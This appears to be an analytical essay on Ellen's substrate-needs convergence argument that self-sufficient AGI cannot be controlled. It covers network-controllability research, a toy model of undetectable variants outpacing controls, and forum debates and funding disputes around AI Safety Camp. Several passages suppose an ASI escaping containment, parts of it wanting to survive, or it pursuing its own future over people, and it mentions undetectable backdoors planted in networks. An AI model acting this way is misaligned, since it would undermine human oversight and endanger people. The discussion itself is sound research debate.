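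The number of nodes a controller needs also depends on what it has to achieve. If it acts on m nodes for T steps, it can send at most 2^(mT) different sequences of signals, so it can steer an n-node network to any of its 2^n states only if mT is at least n. For networks in which each node follows the majority of its inputs, Fok and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound, that m is at least (n + 1)/T. With 1,000 nodes and ten steps, the controller must act on at least 101 nodes. This bound is a true limit on control of the kind Ellen is looking for, and it grows linearly with n.

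Usually, though, people don't need to be able to put a network into every possible state. Left alone, a Boolean network settles into one of a limited number of stable states or cycles, called attractors, which in a gene network may correspond to cell types. Borriello and Daniels (2021), in *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, studied 49 models of biological networks with between 5 and 73 nodes. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that, when held at fixed values, sends the network to a chosen attractor from any starting point. The set typically had fewer than about a dozen nodes, even in the larger networks. Its average size was close to log₂ r, where r is the number of attractors, so a network with 64 attractors would need about six nodes.

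*Is genetic reprogramming a game of “Guess Who?”*, from Arizona State University, where both researchers work, compares this to a children's guessing game. Fixing a node eliminates about half the remaining attractors, just as a good question eliminates about half the remaining characters.

About 2% of the networks they had tested were much harder to control than this rule predicts. Daniels and Borriello (2024), in *Difficult control is related to instability in biologically inspired Boolean networks*, extended the work to 104 biological and 371 random networks to find out why. The difficult ones all had isolated fixed points, meaning stable states that no other state leads to. If s of the r attractors are isolated and the network's core has n_c nodes, the average number of nodes to control is approximately

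log₂ r + (s/r)(n_c − log₂ r)

Controlling a network with 16 attractors and a core of 50 nodes would require controlling about 4 nodes if no attractors were isolated, and about 15 or 16 if four of them were isolated. The researchers regard the hard cases as artefacts of models without random noise, because a real cell would not stay in such an unstable state.

These findings undermine any argument that a system cannot be controlled simply because it has many parts. A network of 73 nodes has more than 10^21 states, yet controlling a handful of nodes can be enough to steer it. Liu and Barabási (2015) conclude in their review of the field, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, that researchers can address many basic control problems without knowing every detail of a system's dynamics.

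However, they do not refute the theory. The biological networks have fixed rules and a fixed number of nodes, whereas an AGI would keep learning and adding parts. More importantly, this kind of control selects among attractors the network already has. According to substrate-needs convergence, a self-sufficient AGI has no lasting state in which humans survive. If that is true, a controller would have no safe attractor to select.

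### What a proof of uncontainability would establish

*Limits to Control* sets out a programme in which a proof that AGI cannot be contained would establish the limits to control but not the convergence on extinction. Those limits do not imply that convergence, even over unlimited time.

Suppose the risk of an AGI causing extinction is 0.1% a year. If it stays at that level, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and that chance falls towards zero over longer periods. If the risk instead halves every century, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving forever. Nobody can guarantee safety in either case, so a proof of uncontainability would be compatible with both. To prove that extinction is inevitable, Ellen's team would have to show that the yearly risks add up without limit, which does not follow from a theorem that safety cannot be guaranteed.

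How much a proof matters also depends on the standard of control it shows to be unattainable. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is impossible, and defines it as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. People lack that kind of control over almost everything they use. Ellen's standard of safety is much lower, since it requires only that conditions on Earth stay survivable, so a proof that control cannot meet it would be far more significant and probably far harder to find. In the ten-input example, nearly every input produces an AND output of 0, and only one produces an output of 1. Only evidence about the physical world can show which of these outputs survivable outcomes resemble.

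A proof could still change priorities, because it would give developers a reason to stop looking for a guarantee. Ellen would then want the field to concentrate on restricting AGI. Someone willing to accept a small risk in return for large benefits would first want to know how large the risk was.

The second stage of the hashiness project was supposed to fill this gap. Ellen distinguishes an internal feedback loop, through which the AGI corrects its own effects, from an external one, in which code spreads because its physical effects help to preserve or multiply it. Uncontainability is about the weakness of the internal loop, while extinction depends on how strong the external one is. Sandberg's outline of the toy model doesn't include selection, hardware or living things. The second stage would therefore need a model of how fast growth-oriented parts spread compared with how fast the AGI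 removes them, and evidence from chemistry and ecology that the conditions these parts favour would kill everyone.

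## The objections, the replies and the reception

Most of the public criticism of substrate-needs convergence is in two LessWrong comment threads, one under Ellen's *The Control Problem*, the other under Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* Most critics granted that an ASI would make mistakes but doubted step 5, the claim that no control system could keep up with those mistakes. Commenters on both sides called this step the main point of disagreement.

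### Whether small errors build up

One reader of Petillo's post saw no reason why small errors should compound until the whole system fails. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by working below the limit of their abilities and adding backups so that errors cancel out. Building such protections takes intelligence, so the reader expected an ASI to find control easier than people do.

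Petillo agreed that his conclusion fails if step 5 is false. But he thought engineering was a poor guide, because an ASI would shape world events and would not depend on the living world to survive. Ellen replied that error correction works very reliably on individual bits, but he questioned whether anyone could define all the relevant errors in a large neural network, let alone in an economy run by machines. He said backups work well in aircraft, whose software stays the same, but questioned whether they help when the code and hardware keep changing.

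His other point was that errors stay small only if nothing selects for the harmful ones, or if the controls catch them thoroughly and quickly enough. This differs from ordinary engineering, where a worn part such as a bolt does not copy itself the way a piece of code might.

Another defender of the theory cited the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes of the same model had led to tighter controls. The example shows that controls can fail where nobody thought to look, but not that failures accumulate, since the aircraft landed safely and airlines then inspected the same panels on other 737 Max aircraft.

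On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with such good error correction that it would almost never become corrupted. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level, such as stored bits, does little to define or detect errors at a higher level, such as what a neural network has learned. He also cited research showing that an attacker can plant flaws in a neural network that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the network. But those flaws are designed to be undetectable, which makes them harder to guard against than the flaws selection can preserve, which only happen to escape notice.

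A reader called Dakara proposed protecting the ASI's values with 100 layers of security. If one layer malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it and the ASI would replace it. The ASI could also consist of 100 units that must all agree before it acts. Only one unit at a time would learn anything new, and if it then proposed something terrible, the others would delete it.

Adding layers works extremely well if they fail independently. If each layer misses half of all dangerous changes, 100 layers together miss about one in 10^30. But if one dangerous change in a million exploits a weakness that all the layers share, adding more layers cannot bring the failure rate below one in a million. The units that have not learned anything new have a similar problem, because they must judge proposals that rest on knowledge they lack.

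By the end of the exchange, Petillo accepted that an ASI's values would pull it in a good direction and that its security could probably defeat human hackers. He wanted researchers to investigate how strong the opposing forces are and how they change as systems become more complex. Dakara agreed. This makes step 5 an open quantitative question, a much weaker position than saying that control has no chance.

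### A simple model of selection and removal

A simple model, which comes from neither the project nor its critics, shows what the quantities are. Suppose that the number of copies of a growth-oriented variant would increase by a share s in each cycle if nothing stopped it, and that the controls then remove a share c of the copies. Each cycle multiplies the number of copies by

(1 + s)(1 − c)

If the variant grows by 5% per cycle (s = 0.05) and the controls remove 10% of the copies, its numbers are multiplied by 0.945 each cycle and it dies out. If the controls remove only 4%, the factor is 1.008 and it spreads. The threshold removal rate is c = s/(1 + s), or about 4.8%. In this example, controls that miss 90% of the copies in every cycle still eliminate the variant, so imperfect control does not by itself imply runaway growth.

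A steady supply of new variants doesn't make the total grow without limit either. If ten new copies appear in every cycle and the factor is 0.945, the total levels off at about 182. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm 182 copies can do.

The controls must remove a larger share of a variant's copies if it multiplies faster. A variant that doubles in each cycle dies out only if the controls remove more than half of the copies, and one that multiplies tenfold only if they remove more than 90%. Software can copy itself very quickly, so the outcome depends heavily on how often the controls check.

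The proponents' best reply is that selection changes which variants the controls face. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies, all growing by 5% per cycle, and that the controls remove 10% of 999 of them but cannot detect the last one:

| Cycle | Detectable copies | Undetectable copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 |
| 50 | 59 | 11 |
| 100 | 3 | 132 |
| 150 | 0 | 1,508 |

By cycle 100, the controls remove less than 0.3% of all copies, down from almost 10%, although they work as well as before. Ellen describes this process when he warns that error correction leaves undetectable variants to spread.

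But the table assumes that the hidden variant stays hidden however common it becomes, and that hiding doesn't slow its growth. If the controls began detecting it at cycle 100 and removing 10% of its copies per cycle, it would be back to a single copy after about 86 cycles. To establish step 5, the proponents would have to show that removal falls below the threshold and stays there, even if the ASI keeps improving its controls.

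### Losing control of parts and losing control of outcomes

Even if some variants escape, people may not lose what they care about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control exists at different levels, and people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. They argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems.

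An ASI could likewise fail to control many of its parts while still keeping the Earth survivable, which is all that Ellen's definition of safety requires. He supports step 5 partly by arguing that selection can act on far more effects than any control system can correct. Chin and colleagues also require a controller to have enough capacity to deal with disturbances, but only those that interfere with its goals. Ellen therefore has to show that some of the uncorrected effects are lethal, which he cannot do by comparing total numbers. He would presumably reply that survival depends on countless conditions that nobody is measuring.

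The paper offers little reassurance about AI in general. It argues that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose control just by causing disruption, even if no AI gains control.

### Time and competence

Another reader assumed that the proofs Petillo mentioned were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The reader thought the process would matter sooner only if the superintelligence were incompetent and devoted too little of its processing to finding and correcting harmful effects.

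Petillo replied that the arguments do not assume infinite time. He accepted that the ASI would be literally incompetent, in that it could not keep the consequences of its actions within its original values. But he said the task was impossible by its nature, so allocating resources better would not help. This is hard to reconcile with his own formula, in which the outcome depends on whether the power of the control system grows faster than the area it has to control. Whether it does is a question of degree, which needs measurements or a proof to settle.

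Dakara pointed out that an ASI might not need to stay safe for long. After testing its security with simulations and the best human hackers, it could spend 20 years giving humanity useful technology and then destroy itself. Landry answered that there might be several ASIs, or parts of one that wanted to survive, and that some important interactions would remain unpredictable however much computing power an ASI had. He compared the idea to expecting a nuclear bomb to contain its own explosion because it "wants to". The comparison depends on the harm being overwhelming from the start, but a risk that nobody can eliminate may still be small over 20 years.

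### Whether an aligned ASI would stop itself

If people can work out that an ASI would become lethal, an aligned ASI could presumably work it out too. One reader compared such an ASI to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf, learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, and would rather kill himself first. Another reader added that a more capable villager would also make sure no werewolf could ever bite anyone again.

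Landry objected that the story assumes a lasting concern for the villagers, which contradicts the theory. An ASI that found alignment impossible might stop caring about people and pursue some other goal, such as its own future or building better successors. The first reader answered that Petillo's post starts from an aligned ASI. I think the reader is right, because a theory meant to cover even the best-designed ASI must account for one that would rather shut down than kill people.

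Petillo replies that an ASI still inside a laboratory could probably shut down safely, and might only need to convince its operators that building ASI is a bad idea. One that had already spread around the world might notice the problem too late. Shutting down could then make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive. An ASI trying to prevent anyone from building another would have to operate on a large scale, which would expose it to the same danger.

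Dakara suggested several forms of restraint short of shutdown. The ASI could refuse to modify itself, merge its subsystems or stop increasing its intelligence. Petillo asked at what point such a system would stop being an ASI. Dakara did not mind if it did, and would have been happy with a system that solved the hardest scientific problems on request through an ordinary chat window.

Such a system might still rely on people to make its chips and repair its buildings. It would then fall outside Ellen's definition of a fully autonomous AI, and so outside the theory. Petillo answered that somebody else would build an unrestrained AI and make the safe one irrelevant. But that argument depends on competition rather than on a fundamental limit. If governments could enforce a ban on self-sufficient AI, people could accept the whole theory and still use very capable systems.

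When Petillo asked about creatures that companies had bioengineered to do an AI's work, Ellen said the theory of substrate-needs convergence would apply to them only to a limited extent, if at all. The problem would return if they uploaded their minds onto machines.

### The missing proof

Readers who asked for a proof of step 5 did not get one they could check, because Ellen wanted them to understand the argument's overall structure first. In his experience, a discussion usually failed unless the other person spent at least a fifth as much time on the argument as he spent explaining it.

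Some critics did put time into the argument and remained unconvinced. Lucius, a former participant in AI Safety Camp, discussed it with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. He later wrote that neither he nor another critic, Quintin Pope, had been able to get through to Ellen, and that continuing had come to feel pointless. Ellen thought both men relied on unsound assumptions. He thought Lucius assumed that an ASI could control any effect that evolution could select for, while Pope treated an AGI as a set of internal agents that someone could track.

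Petillo said that the mathematics behind step 5 was beyond what he understood or could write about, so his summaries can't replace a proof.

The longest exchange under Ellen's essay was with a reader, Mitchell, who agreed that the physical needs of machines would exert real pressure but doubted that it must always prevail. Mitchell suggested that an AI could have an instinct against pollution, much as parents toilet-train a child, and that a civilisation of AIs could have a culture of restraint, much as most Hindus in India do not eat cows. Ellen replied that children depend on their parents and that cows need almost the same environment as people. He argued that virtually every self-sufficient machine would have to show restraint, because a small group that did not could keep growing.

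Mitchell then said it was easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds, and asked what makes it impossible in the real world for every possible mind. Ellen returned to his claim that selection can act on more effects than control can correct, and said a critic would have to show that the selection pressures are simple enough to model. A reader of the exchange told Ellen that his central claim seemed "more asserted than proven".

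Each side asked the other to carry the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to build a self-sufficient AGI should have to give good reasons to think it would be safe. But Ellen claims that safety is impossible, and a critic can reject that claim without showing that any particular AGI would be safe.

### How much attention the posts received

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the site adds up the votes. The tag page *Limits to Control* gave these figures for the project's eight posts at some point after the newest of them appeared on 7 August 2025:

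| Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| *The Control Problem* | 56 | 46 |
| *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* | 16 | 46 |
| "Lenses of Control" | 14 | 0 |
| "Project Moonbeam" | 14 | 2 |
| *Limits to Control Workshop* | 12 | 2 |
| "Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'" | 12 | 9 |
| "The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian" | 8 | 2 |
| "Principles of AI Uncontrollability" | 1 | 0 |

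The first two posts received 92 of the 107 comments, and Ellen, Landry and Petillo wrote many of those themselves. Interest was modest and mostly declined after 2023, although a low score could mean either that readers rejected a post or that they never opened it.

Some readers were sympathetic. One strongly supported more research into whether the control problem is solvable, and thought a firm proof of uncontrollability would change the whole field. Another saw a good case that the risk was plausible but wanted a stronger argument before treating it as important. Mitchell valued the ecological perspective but thought Ellen weakened it by presenting it as a logical certainty.

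### The dispute over funding the camp

The argument also affected AI Safety Camp's reputation. In January 2024, the organisers appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Thomas Kwa replied that funders might have had good reasons to decline. He cited the camp's small number of recent papers and the greater prestige of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors. He also asked why Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing, which he was "90% sure is obvious crankery", and worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad. On the Effective Altruism Forum, his comment scored 91 points and the appeal scored 87.

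Linsefors disagreed, saying that Ellen's reasons for thinking alignment impossible were not very important for the camp, where she and Ellen ran separate streams. Laplace, a former participant who had given the camp €5,000, also considered Ellen's technical posts cranky but called the 2022 camp "fantastic". Ellen admitted that he should not have shared some of Landry's posts, because they were too unpolished to guide readers through the reasoning.

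Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a different reason for not funding it. He was unexcited by most of the proposed research and the people leading it, and thought both had gotten worse since 2021. He did not mention Landry's argument in his explanation.

The dispute resumed a year later in the comments on the next funding appeal, Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025). One commenter who might have covered the shortfall said Ellen was the main reason he would not. He found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and said he had heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen. Linsefors replied that Ellen had never accepted a project that she would have rejected. Ellen answered that he would be interested to see the commenter's reaction once part of the argument was in mathematical form.

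### Activism and the case for slowing AI

Ellen's research and campaigning overlap. In its funding case for edition 11, AI Safety Camp listed both the formalisation work and Stop AI among the projects to slow AI that he was helping to start.

Stop AI makes a precautionary argument in its pitch on the AI Safety Camp project list, alongside a claim about theoretical limits. Unlike that claim, the argument does not need a theorem. Stop AI argues that before an ASI is built, nobody can have experimental evidence that it will stay safe forever, and that if people could not shut it down either, they should assume that the control problem cannot be solved.

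Petillo's outline of the case for the group's blockades relies less on the theory, so someone could reject the theory and still accept the other arguments. The outline starts from the view that AI companies are not on track to meet even the usual standard of alignment, and cites substrate-needs convergence as a reason that standard may be too optimistic. It then argues that market incentives are bad and that ordinary democratic channels may be too slow.

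By 2026, many people were calling for AI development to slow down without claiming that control is impossible. Mitchell had told Ellen something similar in 2023, that if he wanted a ban he would argue that building AI was unwise and hubristic. Ellen agreed that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restrictions. In his exchange with Dakara, Petillo put the difficulty of alignment on a ten-point scale and thought that most current methods would work only if it was about 2 or 3. He saw their debate as whether the difficulty was 9 or 10, and thought that either would justify stopping.

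The distinction matters more for what happens after a pause. If alignment is merely very difficult, researchers could use the time to solve it, as Linsefors hopes. If Ellen is right, no amount of time would be enough and the ban on self-sufficient AI would have to be permanent. Dakara objected to a permanent ban, arguing that humanity faces other dangers, so the risks of an aligned ASI have to be weighed against the risks of doing without one.

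Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical work that assumes a solution exists. Ellen also suggested that it hedge by spending a few million on investigating whether one does, which it could do without accepting his conclusion.
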